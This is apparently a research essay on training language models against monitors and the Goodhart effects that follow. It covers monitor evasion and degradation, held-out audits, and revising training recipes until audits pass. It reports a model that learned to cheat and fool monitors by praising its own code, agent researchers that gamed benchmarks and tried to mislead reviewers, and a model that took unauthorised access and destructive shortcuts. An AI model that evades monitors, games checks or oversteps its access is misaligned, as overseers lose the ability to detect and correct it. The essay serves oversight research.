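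The researchers used six monitors. Four used a language model to rate how suspicious the transcript was from 0 to 10. There were two such models, each with one version that was given only the answer and another that was also given the chain of thought. The weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, had an AUROC of 0.90 at recognising example cheats, and the stronger one, Deepseek-chat, had 0.99. The other two monitors were linear probes, one fitted to honest and cheating solutions to the same programming problems and the other to different material.

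In each run except the controls, the researchers subtracted one monitor's suspicion score from the reward and kept the other five monitors out of training. In the control runs, they subtracted nothing. The probes always read a frozen copy of the original model, so any loss in their accuracy came from changes in the trained model's text. Such a loss is therefore a case of extremal Goodhart.

Aether Research distinguishes evading a monitor from degrading it. A model evades a monitor if its cheating answers start to receive lower suspicion scores, and degrades it if the scores of cheating and honest answers move closer together. The researchers measured the separation between the two groups with d′, the number of standard deviations between their average scores. If all scores fall by the same amount, the model has evaded the monitor without degrading it, and lowering the threshold restores the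 monitor's performance.

Most monitors degraded slightly even in the control runs, probably because the model's answers changed as it learned to cheat. After subtracting this, the researchers found several effects on held-out monitors:

- Training against a probe degraded all four language-model monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, though the error bars were wide.
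- Training against the weaker language model degraded the probes.
- Training against the stronger language model seemed to make most other monitors better at telling cheating from honest answers.

Some of the evasion results were close to null. The model hardly ever evaded the stronger language model, and began cheating against it only when the penalty was very low. Training against a probe may have lowered the weaker language model's suspicion of cheating, but the 90 per cent confidence interval included zero. Evasion carried over most clearly between the two versions of the weaker language model, probably because they share most of their blind spots.

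The researchers also estimated what would happen if a model did evade the stronger language-model monitor. When that monitor's suspicion score fell, the weaker monitor's score fell by about as much or more. This estimate extrapolates from very small changes, since the cheats that did best against the stronger monitor often still scored 0.9 out of 1.

The most detailed numbers come from a single run against the version of the weaker language model that saw the chain of thought. The model being trained began to praise its own code hundreds of times, whether or not it was cheating. The weaker language model came to rate every answer as honest. The stronger one still rated the cheats as suspicious, but it began to rate honest answers containing the same praise as suspicious too. For the version that saw the chain of thought, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. If the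 scores are normally distributed and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, the likelihood ratio of a pass fell from about 32 to 2.8.

Both probes lost all ability to separate the two groups in that run, because they came to score everything as suspicious. At their old thresholds they would have raised far too many alarms, so an auditor would not have been falsely reassured. But an auditor could be misled if the developer decided that the probe was oversensitive and raised its threshold until the model passed. With a d′ of zero, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 at any threshold, so it would provide no evidence.

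Across all the runs, suspicion scores tended to fall together more than d′ did. Aether Research tentatively concludes that held-out monitors are more likely to be evaded than degraded, so auditors could keep many of them useful by resetting their thresholds after training. This requires labelled examples from the new model.

The evidence comes from one starting model, one set of programming problems and a few dozen runs. Some of it is hard to explain, such as cases where a held-out monitor degraded more than the monitor used in training. The researchers say they could not have predicted whether probes and language models would help or harm each other. They think a developer who trained on language-model monitors and audited with probes, or the reverse, would often be fine. But they recommend that anyone who relies on a held-out signal have evidence that it will stay informative after the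 training, or at least a theoretical reason to expect it to.

### How much to hold back

Developers disagree more about how much to give up to keep held-out signals than about whether those signals are useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that developers need at least one test of what a model is really thinking, and that they should never train on that test or "anything remotely similar". He sees no deep reason to treat a model's behaviour and its chain of thought differently, but he considers the chain of thought the best candidate for the held-out test. He would prefer to have several such tests.

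Results from Aether Research suggest that it is hard to judge how similar two audits are. Training against a language model that reads text could degrade a probe that reads activations, and vice versa. Both depended on what the model wrote, although they seem very different.

Kokotajlo was commenting on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 post that is more favourable to training on such signals. The post points out that nearly all alignment training already optimises a proxy, such as a judge's opinion of the model's answers, and argues that this has worked fairly well so far. It favours dividing the available signals between training and evaluation, but suggests that training on all of them might be acceptable if they are diverse enough, because the easiest way to satisfy many different monitors might be to behave well. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model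 learned to use its reasoning to get past each of two kinds of monitor alone, but not both at once.

That would be a reason to expect a higher base rate, but auditors would have no independent way to confirm it. A commenter objected that researchers learn from a held-out measurement whether good behaviour is more likely than hidden misbehaviour. The author replied that the comparison with ordinary machine learning is only an analogy, and that parents rarely avoid teaching a child something just so they can test it later. The author also agreed that held-out signals would be good to have.

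The author prefers training that puts less direct pressure on the monitor. When a monitor catches misbehaviour, the developer could describe the general principle the model broke and train the model to follow it, instead of penalising every flagged answer. This method resembles guided revision, so it can still produce a cosmetic repair if the principle is wrong or the model learns it only superficially.

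Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defends research on using a model's internals in training. He objects to a convention that permits training on behaviour but not on internals, because he thinks the difference depends on facts that nobody has yet established. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces his exchange with Bronson Schoen, who wants to reserve internals for testing. Schoen argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, training may only have hidden it there, and the developer has nothing else to check.

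Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones may still work, and a probe for one concept may still work after the model is trained against a probe for another. He also thinks a developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably fit a new one afterwards. Goodfire's experiments partly support this, though only for behaviour that was visible in the model's output.

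Schoen also worries that the burden of proof will fall on critics, because he expects companies to use any helpful technique until someone shows that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda thinks such research would be fairly easy, but that critics would also have to show either that the technique fails at its purpose or that the tool it breaks was important. He thinks researchers have not yet shown that reading a model's internals does anything important apart from detecting misuse.

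In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes agrees that training current language models directly against interpretability tools is almost certainly a bad idea, unless the tools become good enough to catch every bad thought. But he defends a narrower version, with a different design that he thinks could avoid the most obvious failure. Human compassion inspired the design. Byrnes believes that people feel an innate reward or discomfort when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy or suffering, so some part of the brain must be reading those beliefs.

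His design separates beliefs from desires. The system learns its beliefs by predicting what it will observe, and its desires are a separate function that scores each belief or plan. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs, and its readings affect the reward, but the reward updates only the desires, so no gradient pushes the beliefs to become harder to read. In language models, the same weights hold both beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested gradient routing, which limits the parameters that a training signal can change, but acknowledged that separate parameters for desires may not exist.

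Byrnes later qualified his argument in a footnote. If the system already has a plan to deceive without setting off the tool, and happens to try it, the reward will make it repeat that plan. In the terms used here, the design blocks one route to causal Goodhart but still selects among the thoughts the system already has. Byrnes considers the design worth studying but accepts that it may not work.

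### Testing which audits fail together

Another commenter on the April post proposed an experiment to settle part of the disagreement. Researchers would take models with planted behaviours, such as those in AuditBench, and train them against one of several methods for detecting misalignment. They would then measure how much less often the models showed the planted behaviours, and how much worse the other methods became at detecting those behaviours when they still occurred.

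The test has to measure both whether the behaviour continues and whether the held-out audits still detect it. If the behaviour disappears, those audits should come back clean whether or not they have degraded. If it continues and they still detect it, they have remained informative. The July study is close to this design, but it used cheating that appears in the model's code, and its only interpretability tools were two linear probes. Nobody in the debate cites a version that covers feature activations or circuit findings. Aether Research plans to test tools that companies use in their audits, including natural language autoencoders.

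Six monitors give 30 ordered pairs of a trained signal and a held-out one, and ten would give 90, each of which may behave differently in another model or task. Researchers therefore need to predict which pairs will leave the held-out signal informative. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who compare what the reward encourages in a model's answers with what it encourages in its chain of thought. They found that the chain of thought became less informative when the two were in conflict, as when a task rewards cheating and a monitor penalises any mention of it. This may extend to probes, since a developer could remove the conflict by fixing the task so that it no longer rewards cheating.

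### How selection uses up a held-out audit

An audit can stop being held out even if its score never enters the loss. Suppose a developer trains on one probe and reserves another for a final check. The model fails the check, so the developer revises the training recipe and tries again until a model passes on the fifth attempt. The developer has now used the reserved probe to guide revisions and choose a recipe, even though no model was trained on it.

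This does no harm if the five models come from unrelated recipes, since that is still resampling. But if each revision responds to details of the last failure, the surviving recipe may come to suit the reserved probe, much as it can come to suit a reused set of prompts. Checking monitors several times during training would help to catch their degradation, which was usually gradual in the July study. But frequent checks also increase the risk of fitting the recipe to the probe, and Aether Research warns that developers could easily end up optimising for the checks.

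In an essay quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Beren Millidge compares retraining a model until it passes an audit to running many statistical tests and reporting the one that succeeds. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of tests. If five models are all misaligned and the audit misses 10 per cent of such models, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one passes. Cutting the miss rate to 2 per cent brings that chance below 10 per cent. The stricter threshold will also fail more aligned models, and the correction does not help if retraining has made the probe less accurate.

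Millidge also suggests reserving some interpretability tools and abandoning the whole process if any of them raises an alarm. This keeps the tools informative only if the developer starts again from the beginning. A developer who returns to the last checkpoint before the alarm, changes one dataset and continues has used the alarm as feedback.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes this kind of feedback in practice. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. When the agents find misbehaviour that existing tests miss, OpenAI turns it into a fixed test for comparing models and trying out remedies. This is a sensible way to fix known problems, but once a test has helped to choose a remedy, passing it is no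 longer held-out evidence that the remedy worked.

### What developers say they keep out of training

The clearest public rules concern the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company regards full safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation, as a goal it has not yet reached. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines include hiding the chain of thought from automated graders so that models do not learn to evade monitoring.

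The same guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking a run if the rate exceeds a set threshold. Keeping this measurement out of the reward would not fully protect it, because developers who adjust a run until the rate falls below the threshold are still selecting on the measurement.

OpenAI has not always followed its rule about graders. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company reported that it had accidentally let graders see chains of thought during some training. It found the evidence from these incidents fairly reassuring. It still expects that enough such pressure would make the chain of thought less informative, and it kept the rule. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with the analysis.

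Even without such accidents, the chain of thought would not meet Kokotajlo's standard. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches models to reason about safety rules. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the judge in its reinforcement-learning stage does not see the reasoning, but an earlier stage trains the model directly on examples of reasoning that follows the rules. The post's author thinks this is probably fine. A commenter replied that OpenAI has not published evidence that the method leaves the chain of thought equally informative.

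Anthropic has a broader rule against training directly on its alignment audits and monitors, but those audits are only partly held out because their findings still guide its revisions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company evaluates during training and before deployment how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These evaluations could provide the kind of evidence that Aether Research asks for if they include cases that the monitors used in training would miss.

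Outside auditors could also hold some signals in reserve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Their main tasks include monitoring and debugging training runs, and debugging helps only if OpenAI acts on the findings. To keep a signal held out, the auditors would have to reserve some probes or test cases and, until the final decision, withhold the results from the people who revise the training recipe.

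## Which effect dominates when recipes are revised until audits pass

If a developer keeps revising a recipe until its model passes the audit, every model eventually passes, including those that are still misaligned. The chance that a passing model is aligned then depends mostly on how many of the repairs actually removed the misalignment.

### How many repairs have to be genuine

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recipes and trains one model from each. As in the earlier examples, 10 per cent of the models are aligned, and the audit passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. At the first audit, 90 aligned models pass and 10 fail by accident, while 90 misaligned models pass and 810 fail.

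The developer revises every failing recipe until its model passes. Let q now stand for the share of the 810 failing misaligned models that get a genuine repair, and assume that the 10 aligned models that failed stay aligned. Then:

share of models aligned at the end = 0.10 + 0.81q

The share of models that are aligned ranges from 10 per cent if no repairs are genuine, the same as without an audit, to 91 per cent if all of them are. In the latter case, the other 9 per cent are misaligned models that the developer never revised because they passed the first audit. Resampling gives 50 per cent in MacDermott's example, so guided revision does better only if q, the share of repairs that are genuine, is above about 0.49.

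The chance that a passing model is aligned depends a lot on whether it passed at once or needed revision. If it passed the first audit, the chance is 50 per cent, whatever the value of q. If it failed first, the chance is (10 + 810q)/820, which is almost the same as q. An auditor who knows that a model failed before it passed therefore has to estimate how often this developer's repairs are genuine, and the audit's accuracy on unrevised models doesn't help much with that estimate.

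The break-even point also depends on the base rate. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned, resampling gives about 8 per cent, and guided revision beats it if just over 8 per cent of repairs are genuine. If half of all models are aligned, resampling gives 90 per cent, and the share of genuine repairs, q, has to be above 0.89. Guided revision could therefore help most when alignment is hard, though genuine repairs are probably rarer then too.

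### When the easy repairs run out

Later revisions may genuinely repair a smaller share of the failing models, because developers will probably fix the most obvious causes first. Suppose the first revision genuinely repairs 40 per cent of the failing misaligned models, and this share halves with each further revision. Suppose also that each revision cosmetically repairs 20 per cent of the misaligned models still failing.

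| Revision | Genuine repairs | Cosmetic repairs | Chance that a model passing at this point is aligned | Chance for all models that have passed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 324 | 162 | 67% | 63% |
| 2 | 65 | 65 | 50% | 61% |
| 3 | 19 | 39 | 33% | 59% |
| 4 | 7 | 27 | 20% | 57% |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 11% | 56% |

If the developer continues until every model passes, q is 0.52 and 52 per cent of the models are aligned, which is barely better than resampling. But a model that first passes after the fifth revision has only an 11 per cent chance of being aligned, about the same as an unaudited model. The developer would do better to revise each recipe once or twice and discard the models that still fail.

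If cosmetic repairs ran out as quickly as genuine ones, a pass after many revisions would be as trustworthy as a pass after few.

### The case for causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart is probably the main effect in guided revision. The argument for this has four premises, some much better supported than others.

The developer intervenes on the recipe. This is true by definition, and by Garrabrant's criterion it makes causal Goodhart possible.

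The developer keeps an edit because it changed the audit signal, so the new score doesn't show whether the edit fixed the underlying problem. This is less true when the developer has independent evidence about the cause, as Anthropic did when it traced excessive refusals to an imbalance between datasets.

The least certain premise is that cosmetic repairs are fairly common among the edits developers try. The AuditBench results give it some support, because the choice of training method changed how easily an auditing agent could find a flaw that was still there. But when Goodfire's researchers removed the training data their probe had identified, the model's harmful behaviour fell substantially.

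When each recipe builds on the previous one, cosmetic repairs persist, but the measurement error is usually new in each audit. If each of ten edits has an independent 10 per cent chance of hiding the signal, the chance that at least one of them does is 65 per cent. The measurement error is no larger on average in the tenth audit than in the first.

If all four premises hold, causal effects build up with each revision and eventually outweigh noise. A developer can weaken the fourth premise by returning to the original recipe after each failure, and the third by checking several different signals before keeping an edit.

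### When another effect is larger

Regressional Goodhart is likely to dominate if the developer makes a few blind reruns, changing only the random seed. The developer hasn't aimed any edit at the signal, so a better score is mostly luck, apart from any real differences between the models.

Extremal Goodhart can dominate after one large change, such as replacing most of the safety data or switching training methods, even if the developer made the change for unrelated reasons.

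Adversarial Goodhart dominates if the model has an aim that survives retraining, has information about the audit and can control the signal the audit measures. There is only weak evidence that current models meet all three conditions.

| Variant | What drives the decay | Shape over successive revisions | Warning sign | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best of many noisy scores | Grows quickly at first, then more and more slowly | The winning score gets worse in a second audit | Audit the same model again with new prompts and a refitted probe |
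| Extremal | Movement away from the models and text on which auditors tested the signal | Uneven, with possible sudden drops after large changes | Scores on stored prompts shift, or fall outside the usual range | Compare the old probe with a refitted one on labelled examples from the new model |
| Causal | Edits that change the signal but leave the property in place | Accumulates as the developer keeps more edits | The signal improves more than behaviour does | Apply the same edits to models with a planted behaviour and see whether it continues |
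| Adversarial | An agent's ability to recognise and influence audits | Little change for many revisions, then possibly a steep drop with a more capable model | Behaviour differs between obvious tests and realistic ones | Vary whether the model recognises the test, and look for evidence it cannot control; no test is conclusive |

The tests can give the same result for different changes. For example, a refitted probe may work better than the old one after either a large training change or a small edit aimed at the signal. Auditors need to know what the developer changed to tell these cases apart.

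### One clean score with four possible histories

Suppose the deception probe from the earlier example of a shifted signal gives each model a single score. Aligned models average 0 and misaligned ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm threshold is 1.5. Auditors learn that a retrained model scored below the threshold. If they knew nothing else and 10 per cent of models were aligned, they would put the chance that this one is aligned at 61 per cent.

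The developer may have repeated a short final training stage with ten different seeds and submitted the model with the lowest score. If the unwanted property comes from an earlier stage and the errors are independent, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one of ten misaligned models scores below 1.5. The likelihood ratio then falls from 14 to 2, and the chance that the submitted model is aligned falls to 18 per cent. A second audit would probably expose the problem, because a misaligned model's score should return to around 3.

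The developer may instead have replaced much of the safety data in one revision while the auditors kept the old probe. If misaligned models now average 1 on that probe, the ratio is 1.35 and the chance of alignment is 13 per cent. Running the old probe on new prompts would give a similar clean score, but testing it on labelled examples from the new model would show that it had become less accurate.

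Suppose instead that the developer made six small edits, keeping each one because it lowered the score. If 10 per cent of the resulting models are aligned and the edits have hidden the signal in half of those still misaligned, a clean score is about 1.7 times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. The chance that a model with a clean score is aligned is then 16 per cent. Even a refitted probe might give a clean score, because the model may no longer represent its deceptive answers as false. The auditors could apply the six edits to models with planted deceptive behaviour and check whether those models continue to deceive.

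Finally, the developer may have used nearly the same recipe to train a more capable model. If a fifth of misaligned models could recognise and pass any audit, the ratio would be 3.7 and the chance of alignment 29 per cent. That is the highest figure of the four, but further audits of the same kind would add little. It would be more useful to test the model when it doesn't recognise the audit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes behavioural audits in which researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested.

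### AI agents that revise training recipes

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley used AI agents to run guided revision on a large scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and used the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks to plan the next attempt. The benchmarks all measured behaviour, so the results apply to interpretability signals only by analogy.

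The researchers hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents. In all ten cases, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose between the leading methods, so it was no longer held out. For a final check, they used Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in adversarial conversations. The chosen methods improved behaviour on almost every problem, so many of the repairs seem to have been at least partly genuine.

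The results were much worse when agents optimised for a single benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on the benchmark it was optimising. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent of the gap, so the second score got worse. Three more teams each optimised for one benchmark on harmful requests, and their winning methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks they hadn't used.

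This supports the premise that cosmetic repairs are common, at least when a developer relies on one score. It also suggests that using several varied scores makes such repairs less common.

Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The human researchers could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true value. A typical benchmark has around 200 questions, so noise could add several percentage points, but it could hardly explain a difference of 65 points.

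Some of the later gains on the benchmarks may not have been real improvements. The researchers used Petri to test four deception methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale where lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the top method 5.7. The top method was not clearly safer than the one near the middle. The results for prompt injection were similar, with scores of 2.5 near the middle and 2.1 at the top.

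Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may not be able to produce further improvement, or that models this small may not be able to become much safer. They add that returns could still be rising, but too slowly to show across four methods. Luck in the highest scores, or edits that help only on the visible benchmarks, would produce a similar pattern. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

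In another experiment, agents spent a week optimising a 32-billion-parameter model for its Petri score on ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring version closed far more of the safety gap than the eventual winner (48.0 against 21.6 on the researchers' combined scale), but it also refused more harmless requests. It failed a separate check, as did every other version that scored above the winner. This looks like extremal Goodhart, because the highest safety scores came from models that had become less useful.

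The agents also sometimes cheated, which resembles adversarial behaviour by a development team. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that checked their proposals, and a few attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Resubmitting was the only method that worked, and only one resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard.

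A method can pass a check for lost capabilities even when its scores fall. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Every winning method still passed, because the test could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points. The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that the methods preserved general capability. The later version says that they "largely" did, and its title omits "Reliably".

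Over about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 also tried more than 50 ways to train a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best method reached a Petri score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the agent had optimised for Petri directly, so this score isn't held-out evidence, unlike the Petri results on the smaller models.

Researchers already knew how to measure all these problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is harder to check, and that automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers could then be confident in a model that is still misaligned, even if no AI system had sabotaged the research.

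Neither this study nor the experiments on training against probes measured the four Goodhart effects separately across successive recipes. Researchers could measure them by planting deceptive behaviour in several models, revising each model until it passes, and saving a copy after every revision. Auditing each copy repeatedly would show how much the results depend on luck, and testing the probe on labelled examples would show how much accuracy it had lost. Checking for the planted behaviour would show which revisions had actually removed it. To study adversarial effects, researchers would also need some models with information about the audit and an incentive to influence it. Until someone runs such an experiment, the view that causal Goodhart dominates remains a hypothesis.

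### Retraining after audits at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company revised the model's training after early internal use. Staff had seen the model gain access it had not been given, take destructive shortcuts and go beyond the scope of its tasks. Anthropic added several reinforcement-learning environments that provoked and penalised such behaviour. In some of them, the bad action had already happened, and the model learned to admit it and avoid making things worse.

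Anthropic took several steps to avoid cosmetic repairs. It developed the environments without checking their effect on any evaluation, and made them different from both the evaluations and the internal work where the behaviour had appeared. It also didn't reward the model for completing the task, since that might have encouraged it to misbehave more covertly. The developers therefore didn't choose edits by whether they improved an audit score, which makes causal Goodhart less likely.

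The diagnosis was less certain than the one for excessive refusals. Anthropic believes that a lack of relevant training environments was an important cause, but says that errors in existing environments may also have contributed. Overall, it thinks there is a low risk that Mythos Preview had overfitted its alignment evaluations. It decided not to train against some other behaviours, such as whistleblowing, because it had not investigated their causes thoroughly enough.

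Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, that Anthropic could call the model its best-aligned only because it had superficially trained away evidence of strategic thinking about unwanted actions. He regards that evidence as a warning sign. Anthropic's precautions make a cosmetic repair less likely, but they don't rule it out. If later versions behave better in internal work that the new environments did not imitate, that would be evidence of a genuine repair.

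Researchers also disagree about how much confidence a clean assessment deserves. Anthropic is "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research argues that neither capability tests nor exercises in which auditors look for planted flaws strongly support such claims.

An audit held out for one model can still influence its successor. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview says its findings will inform the release of future models and their safeguards. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said it had renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour and was continuing to expand its alignment training.

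Some test material also reaches training by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of its own risk report. Anthropic published the model's criticisms, including that a mechanism for keeping data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

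### What an audit report should record

An outside reader can't tell from the final score alone which of these histories a model has had. An audit report should therefore state how many models the developer trained and how many times the auditors tested each one. The count should include reruns with a new seed and attempts the developer abandoned, because readers need the full count to estimate how much of the score is luck.

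The report should also describe every failed audit, including which signals raised an alarm and by how much. In the hypothetical example above, a pass after one revision was much stronger evidence than a pass after five. Failures are also evidence about the base rate, so omitting them makes the developer's methods look better than they are.

For each change to the recipe, the developer should record the reason, the evidence about the cause, and whether training restarted from the beginning or from a saved checkpoint. It is best to write the reason down before seeing the next result. Chen and colleagues enforced this by requiring their agents to describe each method in a short paper that nobody could alter after the score came in.

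The report should list which signals the developer consulted before each decision, who saw the results, and in how much detail, so that readers can tell which audits were still held out. It should also list any accidental exposure.

Parts of such a record already exist. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risk has an appendix on how early alignment evaluations had influenced training. The company's later sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section arguing that there was "little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk".

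Developers may not want to publish every detail of their training recipes. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to unpublished evidence. METR broadly endorsed the company's assessment of the risk but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. A developer can also describe a sensitive incident in general terms. In its review of the draft risk report, Mythos 5 recommended this for an incident that Anthropic had redacted completely and that the model considered among the most informative about alignment.
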